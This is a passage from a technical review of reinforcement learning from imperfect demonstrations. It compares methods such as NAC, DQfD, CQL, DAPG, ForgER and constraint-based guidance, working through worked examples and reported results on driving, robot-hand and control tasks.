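| Walker2d | 4,065.45 | 3,155.78 | 2,319.36 |

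The filtered version scored lower than the gradual one on every task, by 62% on Ant, 79% on HalfCheetah and 22% on Walker2d. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the filter has no smooth transition from imitation to reinforcement learning, and because the critic's early errors weaken the generator's guidance.

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the filtered agent did worse than the agent with no demonstrations, which weak guidance alone can't explain. If the filter had only cut off the guidance too early, the agent would have trained much like plain TD3 and probably scored about the same. More likely, the filter let the generator's guidance through in states where it was bad, or switching the guidance on and off disrupted training.

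The two versions also differed in how strongly they imitated. *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, writes the filtered loss as a plain sum of the imitation and reinforcement learning terms, with no weights that change over time. Every suggestion that passed the filter therefore kept its full weight until the end of training. A fairer comparison would tune that weight, or combine the filter with the schedule.

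Filtering was also harder here than in the stacking study because the filter was applied to the generator's suggestions instead of recorded actions, and the generator was unreliable in states that the demonstrations didn't cover. The critic often had to compare two actions without data on the outcome of either. The comparison doesn't establish that schedules are better in general, since it covers one form of filter on three tasks and the table gives no measure of variation between runs.

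Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a schedule reduces the influence of every demonstration at the same rate, so the agent may end up ignoring good ones it could still learn from.

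## Training on demonstrations with the reward alone: normalized actor-critic

Filters and schedules control how strongly an imitation loss affects the agent. *Normalized actor-critic* (NAC), the algorithm that Gao and colleagues tested against DQfD, has no imitation loss. It trains on the demonstrations with a reinforcement learning loss and keeps using that loss when the agent begins to act. Ordinary Q-learning can be used in the same way, but it learns very little from demonstrations alone.

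### What Q-learning misses in a recording

A TD update directly changes the value estimate only for the recorded action. Suppose a recorded driver steers left and earns a high return. Q-learning raises the value of steering left, but the return may have been high because steering left was a good choice or because the car was in such a good position that any action would have worked. Gao and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on good driving can't tell which. A neural network makes the problem worse because the actions share most of its parameters, so raising one action's value tends to raise the others.

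In a table, the ranking of an untried action depends on its starting value, not on any evidence about that action. With estimates that started at zero and a reward of −1 per move, the warehouse robot ranked the untried aisle above the operator's left turn. If the reward were 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the same table would rank all of the operator's moves above the alternatives.

Q-learning's targets then carry any overestimate back to earlier states, as Li explains. An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct the overestimate by trying the action.

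### Values that depend on every action

NAC uses *entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus to the task reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. Entropy, $H$, measures that variety and is highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The value of a state and the matching policy are then

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

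As $\alpha$ shrinks, $V$ approaches the highest Q-value and the policy almost always picks the best action. Gao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in their driving experiments. At that setting, an agent choosing between two actions picks the better one 99.3% of the time if its Q-value is 0.5 higher, but only 73% of the time if it is 0.1 higher.

*Soft Q-learning* trains these values with the target $\hat Q = r + \gamma V(s')$. Its update has the same gap as ordinary Q-learning, because it adjusts only the recorded action:

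$$\text{step} \propto \nabla Q(s,a)\,\left(\hat Q - Q(s,a)\right)$$

NAC's actor update subtracts one more term:

$$\text{step} \propto \left(\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla V(s)\right)\left(\hat Q - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Since $V(s)$ depends on the Q-values of all the actions, this step also changes the Q-values of actions that the demonstration doesn't show. For example, with two actions whose Q-values are both 0, $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 1, each action has a probability of 0.5, so raising either Q-value by a small amount raises $V$ by half as much. Subtracting $\nabla V$ therefore leaves a factor of 0.5 for the demonstrated action and −0.5 for the other.

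| Target for the demonstrated action | Soft Q-learning | NAC's actor term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | demonstrated +0.5, other unchanged | demonstrated +0.25, other −0.25 |
| −0.5 | demonstrated −0.5, other unchanged | demonstrated −0.25, other +0.25 |

The actor term moves the policy towards a demonstrated action that does better than its current estimate and away from one that does worse. Since the formula for $\pi$ gives $Q - V = \alpha \log \pi$, the actor term is a behaviour cloning step multiplied by the gap between the target and the estimate. This multiplier, which DQfD's margin loss lacks, can be negative and falls to zero once the estimate is right.

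"Better" here means better than the current estimate, which is nearly arbitrary early in training. If the warehouse robot's estimates start at zero and every move has a reward of −1, all of the operator's moves turn out worse than estimated, and the actor term pushes the robot towards untried actions however well the operator drives. If the reward were instead 1 on arrival, the actor term would push the robot towards the operator's moves.

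### The critic's share of the update

NAC also trains $V$ directly, by reducing $\frac{1}{2}(V(s) - \hat V(s))^2$. The target $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the actions the agent would choose, plus the entropy bonus. A recorded step gives $\hat Q$ for only one action, so the simplest estimate uses that value in place of the average.

With this estimate, the critic term in the first row of the table adds 0.25 to both actions. This cancels the other action's fall, so the full update is +0.5 and 0, the same as in soft Q-learning. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) had already proved the general result that, when the actions come from the agent's current policy, the soft Q-learning gradient is the sum of a policy gradient and a value-error gradient. NAC can therefore differ from soft Q-learning only on data from another policy,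 such as a teacher's.

On a demonstrated step, adding NAC's two terms gives the soft Q-learning step plus

$$\left(Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s)\right)\nabla V(s)$$

where $\bar Q(s)$ is the average Q-value under the agent's own policy. If the agent prefers an action that the recording doesn't show, this extra term is negative and lowers the values of all the actions in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the recorded action has a correct estimate of −1, an untried action is still at 0, and $\alpha$ is 1. Soft Q-learning changes nothing. NAC lowers the untried action by about 0.53 and the recorded one by about 0.20. Further updates bring the recorded action back to −1 and lower the untried one to the same level.

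So NAC reduces the overvaluation of untried actions, but in this small case it leaves the two actions tied instead of ranking the teacher's higher. Gao and colleagues explain the method using only the actor term, which makes the preference for demonstrated actions look stronger than the full update would make it in the tabular case.

### Driving from recordings

Most of the experiments used Torcs, a racing game. The agent received small greyscale images and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed control, five times a second. The reward grew with speed along the lane, fell with sideways motion and distance from the lane's centre, and was −10 when the car was damaged.

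In the main test, the teacher was a trained Q-learning agent that acted at random 1% of the time. It supplied 300,000 recorded steps, or nearly 17 hours of driving. Gao and colleagues averaged the learning curves over ten runs. When trained on the recordings alone, NAC earned more reward than any other method, while Q-learning and soft Q-learning did poorly. Once the agents began to drive for themselves, most methods could eventually learn, but only NAC and DQfD performed relatively well from the start, and NAC stayed ahead.

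A network trained by behaviour cloning also did well on the demonstrations, then got much worse once it began training in the environment. The researchers had used its outputs as initial Q-values. Those outputs rank the actions but don't estimate returns, so the first TD updates probably overwrote them.

Grand Theft Auto V has other traffic and more varied roads. The game ran too slowly for a full comparison, so Gao and colleagues tested only NAC and DQfD there. NAC performed better both before and after the agents began to drive.

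Demonstrations from a nearly optimal teacher are a weak test of conflicts with the reward. In a more realistic test, three non-experts played Torcs for three hours each, which gave about 150,000 steps. Their styles differed, and they improved as they played. Behaviour cloning did much worse than the other two methods. DQfD led at first, but NAC soon overtook it. Gao and colleagues suggest in one place that the margin loss did harm because the demonstrations were suboptimal, and in another that DQfD overfitted. These faults are different, since a network can overfit a small set of perfect demonstrations, and more data would reduce overfitting but would not correct a teacher's consistent mistake. Without a run in which the margin loss was reduced or removed, we cannot tell which fault mattered.

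In the most controlled test, the researchers deliberately corrupted the demonstrations. While the trained agent drove, they replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of its actions with the action it rated worst, so the car also had to continue from the resulting bad positions. Performance fell most for behaviour cloning and somewhat less for DQfD, while NAC performed well at all three levels.

This is strong evidence that NAC can use demonstrations containing gross errors, but these errors are unusually easy to learn from. The recordings show terrible actions with their low rewards, as well as good actions in similar states. Clean recordings don't give Q-learning this evidence about bad choices. The warehouse operator's recordings, by contrast, never show the aisle, so an agent can't learn the aisle's value from them, whatever loss it uses. That is why NAC needed practice to find the shorter path in the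 grid world.

NAC's advantage also depended on the amount of data. With 300,000 steps from the trained agent, NAC was well ahead. With 10,000 steps, about half an hour of driving, it only matched the methods with a supervised loss.

In the last test, the researchers replaced the reward with the square of the car's speed, regardless of direction. An agent trained on this reward has to learn that leaving the road or hitting something will slow it down later. NAC still did best on the recordings by the end of training, while DQfD's performance collapsed. One possible reason is that squared speeds can be large, and a margin loss with a fixed margin and weight has less influence when the TD errors are large. If so, DQfD failed here because its imitation loss was too weak, the opposite of lock-in.

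### Whether the method learns "without bias"

Gao and colleagues write that NAC can learn "without bias in the face of low-quality demonstration data". Their derivation supports this claim only with a correction that the final algorithm leaves out.

The policy gradient behind NAC is an average over actions that the agent would choose, while the demonstrations contain actions that the teacher chose. *Importance weights* correct the mismatch by multiplying each step by

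$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)},\; 10\right)$$

where $\mu(a|s)$ is the teacher's probability of taking the action. An untrained agent with nine actions gives each about 11%. In the main Torcs test, the teacher's preferred action had a probability of about 99%, so the weight on a typical step would start near 0.11. A rare random action would have a weight of 100, cut to 10. Most of the data would therefore count for little, while a few unusual steps had a large effect. For human teachers, someone would also have to estimate $\mu$.

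The weights consistently made the results worse, even in training on demonstrations alone, so Gao and colleagues dropped them. They suggest that the weights added too much variance to justify the reduction in bias. Dropping them was a reasonable engineering decision, but it means the algorithm they tested is not the unbiased policy gradient they derived.

The two-action problem illustrates the size of the bias. The teacher's usual action still gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 1.0, but the teacher now takes the better action in 10% of the recordings. Tabular soft Q-learning learns both values correctly and, with $\alpha = 0.1$, picks the better action 99.3% of the time. Unweighted NAC, with the critic's target taken from each recorded step, settles at values of about 0.48 and 0.58 and picks the better action only about 72% of the time. (These figures are calculated from the published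 formulas, not measured in an experiment.) NAC ranks the actions correctly, but its policy has moved towards the teacher's usual action. Importance weights would remove the difference between the two methods here.

The bias disappears on data from the agent's own current policy, and in the published algorithm this happens soon after the agent starts to act. The algorithm draws its batches only from the demonstrations for a set number of steps, then from a replay buffer to which the agent adds its own experience. DQfD never drops the demonstrations, so the two methods differed in both their update rules and their continued use of demonstrations. NAC's success after practice may be due as much to dropping the demonstrations as to its update rule. Testing a version of DQfD that dropped them at the same point would separate the two effects.

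NAC can still fail to find a better action. In the original two-action problem, where the teacher never takes the better action, suppose NAC begins to act with a value of 0.5 for the teacher's action and 0 for the untried one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it tries the other action in about 0.67% of episodes, close to the 0.5% of a DQfD agent that makes 1% of its moves at random. Because NAC trains on the reward alone, nothing counteracts what it learns from these attempts, and it ends up choosing the better action. If training had lowered the untried action's value to −0.5, the agent would try it only about once in 22,000 episodes. Lowering the values of untried actions further makes the agent follow its teacher more reliably, but it also makes a better action harder to find.

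The entropy bonus also changes the objective slightly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and two actions whose values differ by 0.1, a fully trained agent still picks the worse one about 27% of the time. A designer who wants the highest return can have the trained agent always take the action with the highest Q-value, or lower $\alpha$ during training.

### Recordings without rewards

NAC needs a reward for every step of a demonstration. In *Pretrain Soft Q-Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) developed a related method for demonstrations without rewards. The agent trains on its own rewarded experience with soft Q-learning, while a second set of updates uses the demonstrations.

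The method replaces the missing rewards with an assumption that the teacher earns more than the agent. If the critic's estimates contradict this, an update raises the values of the demonstrated actions relative to the others. Another update adjusts the policy while holding the Q-values fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues separate the two updates because they proved that a single update through both the Q-values and the policy would be the same as behaviour cloning.

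The assumption is plausible only while the agent is worse than its teacher, so the method stops using the demonstrations after a set period and continues with soft Q-learning alone. The reported results on Atari games are better than those of methods that copy the teacher, including methods with a margin loss. But the designer has to choose when to stop, and an agent that overtakes its teacher before then will train on a false assumption.

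### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

Independent replications of the driving experiments are hard to find. Later research has mostly addressed the overvaluation of untried actions with *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains on a fixed dataset, and *offline-to-online* methods, which then continue training in the environment. *SMAC* (2026) groups the usual remedies into three: training the policy to stay close to the data, keeping untried actions out of the TD target, and explicitly lowering the estimates for actions outside the data (*pessimism*).

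*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) is the best-known pessimistic method, and its version for discrete actions is closely related to NAC. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), which applies it to mobile networks, writes the loss as the TD loss plus

$$c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $c$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, the bracket is $V - Q$, the same quantity as in NAC's actor term. NAC multiplies its gradient by a signed error, while CQL multiplies it by a fixed positive number. In the worked example, CQL's extra term would raise the demonstrated action and lower the other whether the target was 0.5 or −0.5. The bracket also equals $-\log \pi(a|s)$, the standard behaviour cloning loss for a policy that chooses among discrete actions. CQL reaches a cloning loss by way of pessimism.

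Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, similarly criticise pessimistic methods in general, describing the pessimism as a behaviour cloning anchor that can hinder online improvement when the recorded actions are suboptimal. They add that CQL can keep lowering the values of untried actions without limit, which the agent later needs many updates to undo. *Calibrated Q-learning* (Cal-QL) stops the penalty from lowering a value below that of a reference policy. If the operator were the reference, the penalty would push the aisle's value no lower than −6.51, the return of the outside route. The true value is −3.44, so the estimate would still be too low, but the robot would have less to unlearn.

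CQL and Cal-QL train the critic to rank every recorded action above every untried one. Choi and Xu instead divide the recordings into successes and failures. For a successful attempt, they train the critic to rank the recorded action first, then a slightly altered copy, then a more heavily altered copy, and then a random action. An action from a failed attempt only has to rank above a random one. The TD loss remains active and can correct a wrong ranking.

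The tests started with robot policies that had already learned by imitation. In two of the three tasks with little data, the starting policy succeeded only about 20% of the time, so most of the recorded attempts were failures. Across the three tasks, with three runs per method, the average success rate after training was 38.2 percentage points higher than with the next best method. With more simulated data, training raised a real robot's success rate at stacking cubes from 43.1% to 88.9%.

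The ranking separates successes from failures but doesn't separate good successes from poor ones. The operator's ten-move drive reaches the loading bay, so it counts as a success, and each of its moves, including the turn into the aisle, would rank above a random alternative. Only the TD loss could correct this, after the robot had tried the aisle.

Some methods try to find untried actions worth keeping. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) trains the critic on altered copies of recorded actions and reduces their targets by the squared distance from the original, so a small change lowers the target only slightly. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorts actions outside the data into beneficial and detrimental ones. In its analysis of states from the dataset, the actions it labelled beneficial had higher Q-values. Because those values are the critic's estimates,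 the result shows that the labels agree with the critic, not that the actions would earn more reward.

When training moves into the environment, performance often falls sharply at first, which *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) attributes to the change in the training data. This makes it risky to drop the pessimism then. Choi and Xu tried switching to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss after training offline with CQL, Cal-QL or their own method. The switch helped in some tasks, but in a large maze where the only reward came from reaching the goal, all three methods failed after the switch, while the versions that kept their extra loss had some success. NAC's correction likewise fades as the agent's own data replace the demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues tested it mainly on driving tasks with frequent rewards, where an agent can recover much more easily from a bad start.

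## Reducing the weight of demonstrations over time, or turning it into a constraint

NAC drops the imitation loss altogether. Many designers prefer to keep one because it helps an agent that can't yet find the reward, but they then have to end its influence before it holds the agent to the teacher's mistakes. They can shrink the loss on a schedule, or replace it with a constraint that takes effect only when the agent would move more than a set distance from the teacher's behaviour.

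### A weight that shrinks with every iteration

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, hammer in a nail, open a door and turn a pen. Their algorithm, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), first clones 25 demonstrations of the task. The cloned hammering policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The recordings showed how to hit the nail, but the agent couldn't use that advice until it could hold the hammer reliably. DAPG therefore keeps the demonstrations in every later update, which follows the gradient

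$$g = \sum_{\text{agent's steps}} \nabla \log \pi(a|s)\, A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{\text{demonstrated steps}} \nabla \log \pi(a|s)\, w_k$$

The first sum is an ordinary policy gradient. $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, so actions that do better than the policy's average become more likely. The second sum is a behaviour cloning gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w_k = \lambda_0\, \lambda_1^k\, \max A$$

Here $k$ counts the iterations so far, and the maximum is over the agent's own latest steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues set $\lambda_0$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_1$ to 0.95 in all their experiments. If the best advantage in a batch is 2, each demonstrated step starts with a weight of 0.2. If the best advantage stayed at 2, the weight would halve about every 13.5 iterations.

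The decaying weight is based on the premise that the teacher's actions are at first at least as good as the agent's. Once the agent performs about as well as the teacher, the extra term only biases the gradient. A more natural weight would be the advantage of each demonstrated action, which is negative for a mistake, but measuring it would take additional trials or assumptions. The published formula gives a teacher's mistake the same positive weight as the teacher's best action, and that weight decreases only with time.

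The formula does adjust to the scale of the reward, unlike DQfD's margin loss. If a designer multiplies every reward by 12, the advantages and therefore $w_k$ grow by the same factor, so the balance between reward and demonstrations stays the same. DAPG also rescales every update to a fixed size, so the decaying weight changes only the direction of the updates, which depends more and more on the reward.

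The table shows how many iterations each agent needed to succeed in 90% of its attempts. The agent with demonstrations received a reward only for completing the task. The comparison agent had no demonstrations but received a *shaped* reward, hand-tuned to give credit for partial progress. The last column is calculated from the published constants.

| Task | Without demonstrations, shaped reward | DAPG | Decay factor left at that point |
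|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 880 | 52 | 7% |
| Hammer a nail | 448 | 55 | 6% |
| Open a door | 146 | 42 | 12% |
| Turn a pen | 864 | 30 | 21% |

DAPG solved each task in the equivalent of about three to six hours of robot time. But these results provide little evidence about conflicting demonstrations, because every human demonstration was a success and the agents reached 90% success while the cloning term was still active. Rajeswaran and colleagues write that performance was "not very sensitive" to the two constants, but they report no run with a fixed weight.

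A year later, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used DAPG on physical robot hands. It describes the earlier simulated policies as scoring higher than the demonstrations while keeping their style. A loss that fades would be expected to have this effect, because if several ways of gripping a hammer earn the same reward, the agent has no incentive to abandon the demonstrated grip. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) says DAPG became a common method for robot hands, although a later off-policy method, AWAC, learned faster and from less data in a direct comparison.

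### How long a locked-in agent has to wait

In the two-action problem with 10% demonstrations and 1% random moves, an agent that already prefers its teacher's inferior action switches to the better one once the weight of the margin loss falls below about 0.09. If the weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.95 each round, the switch takes about 48 rounds. With a factor of 0.99, it takes about 240.

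The learning curve is flat for most of that time. While the weight is above about 0.23, the margin loss is strong enough to keep the teacher's action ahead by the full margin of 0.8, so the agent's estimates don't change. This phase lasts about 29 rounds with a decay factor of 0.95 and 145 with 0.99. The lead then shrinks, but the agent keeps choosing the teacher's action until the other action's estimate is higher. At that point the average reward jumps from about 0.50 to nearly 1.0. With a factor of 0.95, the jump comes shortly after round 40, so a designer who stopped the run there for lack of progress would miss it.

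These numbers apply when the estimates settle within each round. In practice, the estimates lag behind changes in the weight because only 0.45% of the training samples come from the better action.

If the teacher's action lowered the agent's reward by only 0.05 per episode instead of 0.5, the weight would have to fall to about 0.009 before the agent switched, which takes 92 rounds at a decay factor of 0.95 per round. Cutting random moves from 1% to 0.1% also delays the switch to round 92, because in this problem the weight has to fall below roughly nine times the share of random moves. Many training programs reduce random moves on a separate schedule. If that schedule runs as fast as the decay of the imitation loss, the agent may never switch.

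### Reducing the share of demonstrations instead

Skrynnik and colleagues keep the margin loss at a weight of 1 and gradually remove demonstrations from the batches. In their algorithm, ForgER (forgetful experience replay), the share of demonstrations in each batch falls linearly from 100% after pre-training to zero at episode $d$, which the designer chooses.

In the two-action problem, lock-in depends mainly on the product of the share and the weight, so halving either one reduces the teacher's influence by about the same amount. With a weight of 1, the share has to drop below about 1%. A linear decay reaches that level only in the last 5 episodes if $d$ is 500 and the last 25 if $d$ is 2,500. This fits the Lunar Lander results, where the agents' scores improved greatly only after the demonstrations were gone. But Lunar Lander is far more complicated than a choice between two actions, so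 the agreement is suggestive at most.

If the designer lowers the weight on the imitation loss, the agent still trains on the teacher's steps with the TD loss and learns from them which states lead to reward. Removing the steps takes away that information too. A designer who trusts the recorded outcomes but not the teacher's choices should therefore lower the weight. Lowering the share of teacher steps in the training data makes more sense when the recordings themselves are wrong.

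A recorded step can pair an action with a result it wouldn't produce when the teacher and the agent have different controls. In Minecraft, people can turn the camera by any angle, while the agent chose from a short list of actions. Skrynnik and colleagues replaced each human action with one from the list. If the replacement is poor, the agent learns something false even from the TD loss. On a wood-chopping task, they tried a crude list of 7 actions and a better one of 10. Removing the demonstrations over 50 episodes worked better than keeping them at a constant 10% with the crude list, but made no significant difference with the better one.

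However, forgetting was not always the best way to handle a weak teacher. On three simple control tasks, POfD, which applies a fixed penalty on distance from the teacher, did better than ForgER when the demonstrations scored poorly and about as well when they scored highly. ForgER did clearly better on two other tasks, where high-scoring demonstrations had gone through the same kind of crude conversion.

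*From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) froze a cloned robot policy and trained a small correction to its actions. The study separately varied the penalty on the size of the correction, which kept the agent close to the teacher's behaviour, and the share of demonstrations in the training batches, which fell over time. On two short tasks, picking up a can and placing a square nut, a penalty weight of 50 worked best, and 100 or 150 made the final policy worse. The same two tasks benefited from a larger initial share of demonstrations, so an agent can need a weak penalty and plenty of the teacher's data at the same time. On a task that required hanging a tool precisely, a weight of 100 was best, and removing the demonstrations from the batches lowered the final success rate.

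### Too fast and too slow

If the demonstrations lose their influence too soon, the agent loses its guidance before it can earn reward by itself. Its score starts near the cloned policy's, falls as the weight shrinks and doesn't recover. In the Lunar Lander tests with high-scoring demonstrations, agents that lost them immediately after pre-training never performed well. With the worst demonstrations, in which the lander crashed, the fastest forgetting gave the highest scores.

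A decay schedule that worked on one task can be too fast for a harder one. DAPG's decay factor of 0.95 suited tasks that the agent solved in about 50 iterations. If an agent needed 200 iterations to reach its first reward, the decay would have reduced the weight by more than 99.99% by then.

When the decay is too slow, the score levels off, often near the teacher's, and rises again only late in the schedule. The curve also flattens when the agent has already found the best policy. A designer can distinguish the two cases by continuing a copy of the run with the weight set to zero, provided that the copy runs for long enough. Skrynnik and colleagues saw the score dip before it rose, and the dip lasted longer when the agent had trained longer on demonstrations. Restoring the demonstrations after the first bad episodes would undo the decay before the score could rise. It is safer to save the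 agent before the decay begins, choose in advance how long to wait, and return to the saved copy only if the score is still low after that.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a decreasing penalty on OpenVLA, a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained the model in simulation with PPO and penalized its *KL divergence* from a copy trained only by imitation. KL divergence here measures how much the two models' action probabilities differ. The penalty's weight stayed constant for the first 100,000 steps, fell linearly to zero by step 300,000, and stayed there for the rest of the million steps.

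| Initial weight | Penalty after step 300,000 | Success, training conditions | Success, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | none | 82% | 63% |
| 0.6 | none | 93% | 77% |
| 0.6 | still at 0.6 | 86% | 75% |

Without any penalty, PPO reached 75% and 64% after the same number of steps, and it needed twice as many steps to match the best row. The imitation-trained copy used as the reference scored 82% and 62%. The agent with the constant penalty surpassed that reference, but in familiar conditions it ended 7 points below the agent whose penalty had faded.

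In new conditions the gap was only 2 points, and Poyarkov and colleagues trained each version once or twice, so the gap could be due to chance. Chance may also explain why the weakest penalty did worse than none. The highest weight they tried worked best, so a higher one might have worked even better. In a similar comparison with a language model, *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) also got the highest final reward by removing the guidance well before training ended.

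A schedule based on step counts does not depend on how well the agent is doing. A designer can instead reduce the weight when the agent reaches a set level of performance, as Kim, Niekum and Deshpande did when they ended imitation of the teacher at a 65% success rate. That rule still treats all of the teacher's advice alike, and it works only if the agent can reach that level while imitating.

### From a penalty to a constraint

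Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, argue that the form of the loss is at fault, and not just its weight. A penalty method looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_E)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy and $D$ measures how much the two policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take. A constraint method looks for the highest $J(\pi)$ among the policies with

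$$D(\pi, \pi_E) \leq d$$

where $d$ is a tolerance.

Jing and colleagues call an expert imperfect if its policy doesn't achieve the highest possible return. Such a policy is either a local optimum, which only a large change would improve, or not an optimum at all, in which case a small change would improve it. The definition applies to the policy and not the recordings, so bad luck in one episode doesn't make an expert imperfect. It covers a wide range of experts, from one who wastes a single move to one who fails every time. Jing and colleagues separately call demonstrations imperfect when there are too few of them, because $D$ is then hard to estimate.

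A fixed penalty for distance from the teacher does no harm at the end of training if the teacher is perfect, because matching the teacher then gives the highest return and no penalty. But the penalty usually moves the optimum towards an imperfect teacher, as a fixed cloning loss does.

For example, suppose the learner chooses a single number $x$ and the return is $-(x-1)^2$, so the best choice is 1, but the teacher chooses 0.5. The penalty is $\lambda(x-0.5)^2$, and the constraint is that $x$ must lie within a given radius of 0.5.

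| Rule | Choice of $x$ | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.75 | −0.0625 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.002 |
| Constraint, radius 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.04 |
| Constraint, radius 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty leaves $x$ short of 1, however small its weight is. A constraint with a radius of 0.6 allows any $x$ between −0.1 and 1.1. If $x$ starts at −2, the constraint first brings it to −0.1, and from there the return alone moves it to 1.

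A constraint works like a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. With a radius of 0.3, the agent reaches the same solution as it would with a penalty weight of 2/3. With a radius of 0.6, the equivalent weight at the solution is zero. This weight is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, and it is positive only when the constraint keeps the agent from a higher return.

The result depends on the tolerance. If the teacher chose −1 instead of 0.5, a radius of 0.6 would hold the agent at −0.4, with a return of −1.96. The constraint would then do worse than a penalty with a weight of 1, which would let the agent reach 0, with a return of −1. Jing and colleagues prove that there is always some finite $d$ for which the best policy satisfies the constraint, but this result is of little use, since the distance between the best policy and the teacher is itself such a number. The proof doesn't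 help a designer find that distance without knowing the best policy. A huge tolerance doesn't help either, because the demonstrations then give no guidance.

### Loosening the limit

The algorithm of Jing and colleagues gets round this by starting with a small tolerance and enlarging it after every update:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k (1 + \epsilon)$$

It measures $D$ with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the average similarity of state-action pairs within each set of recordings with the similarity between the two sets. Each update looks for the policy change that most raises the return while keeping $D$ below $d_k$ and the new policy close to the previous one. If no policy that close meets the limit on $D$, as often happens early in training, the algorithm ignores the reward and only reduces $D$, which amounts to pure imitation of the teacher.

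So this method has a schedule too. In the one-number problem, suppose the radius starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.2% per update, one of the rates that Jing and colleagues tried. The agent would stay at the edge of the allowed region, earning less than it could, until the radius reached 0.5 after about 806 updates. The method's advantage over a decaying penalty is that the demonstrations stop affecting the agent's final choice as soon as the best policy lies inside the limit, whereas a penalty distorts that choice until its weight reaches zero.

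Tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, used four fixed tolerances between 1 and 0.000001. The largest gave almost no guidance, and a tolerance that was too small lowered the final score. A growing tolerance generally did better than a fixed one, and small changes in the growth rate made little difference.

### Six control tasks with one demonstration each

For their main comparison, Jing and colleagues trained experts on six simulated control tasks, saved each expert before it finished learning, and recorded one episode from it. The learning agents received a sparse reward, usually 1 point for reaching a goal or moving far enough. The scores below use each task's original, more detailed reward.

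| Task | Demonstration | Reward alone | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 81 | −1 | 83 |
| DoublePendulum | 1,488 | 303 | 218 |
| Hopper | 970 | 17 | 119 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 2 | 9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,110 | 979 | 162 |
| Ant | 1,942 | −2,333 | 968 |

Neither signal alone was enough to match the demonstration, except on MountainCar. Among the methods that combined both signals, the constraint did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The most striking result was on Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to walk.

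| Method on Ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Cloning first, then reinforcement learning | −5,377 |
| Fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Penalty with a decaying weight | −117 |
| POfD | −69 |
| Constraint | 2,646 |

Of the five methods, only the constraint beat the demonstration. But a shift in the optimum can't explain why the others did so badly. A penalty that pulls an agent towards a teacher that scored 1,942 should leave the agent near that score, and even pure imitation reached 968. The agents trained with a penalty scored far below both, so their training must have failed in some other way. Jing and colleagues describe the penalty methods' gradients as noisy.

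The difference between the two rewards may also have contributed. Ant's original reward penalizes large joint movements and the sparse reward doesn't, so an agent can satisfy the sparse reward while thrashing about and still score terribly on the original. The experts had trained on the original reward, so part of the constraint's advantage may come from keeping the agent close to them, which would improve its score in ways that the sparse reward couldn't.

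Another of their tests, on HalfCheetah, mixed imperfect demonstrations with perfect ones in different proportions. The constrained method outperformed POfD even when all the demonstrations were perfect, although a penalty shouldn't move the optimum at all in that case. Here too, at least some of the advantage must come from other parts of the algorithm, such as its cautious updates.

### A separate limit for each state

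The methods so far use one weight or tolerance for the whole task, even if the teacher is excellent at one stage and poor at another. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, set a different limit for every state. Their algorithm, SiLRI, trains physical robot arms while a person watches and takes over when necessary. It starts with 20 recorded demonstrations and adds the person's actions during interventions.

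Zhao and colleagues noticed that operators act consistently at some stages of a task and not at others. In 20 recordings of a person hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the movements for picking up the knot were nearly identical, while those in stages that needed precision varied widely. The researchers treat this variation as a sign that the operator is unsure and that the agent should rely more on the reward.

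SiLRI fits a network to the human actions that predicts, for each state, an average action $\beta(s)$ and a spread $\sigma(s)$. The agent's action $\pi(s)$ should satisfy

$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\|^2 \leq 6\,\sigma(s) + 0.1$$

The 6 is the number of movement commands, each ranging from −1 to 1. The agent's action may be up to about 0.32 from the average human action when there is no spread, and up to about 1.38 away when the spread is 0.3.

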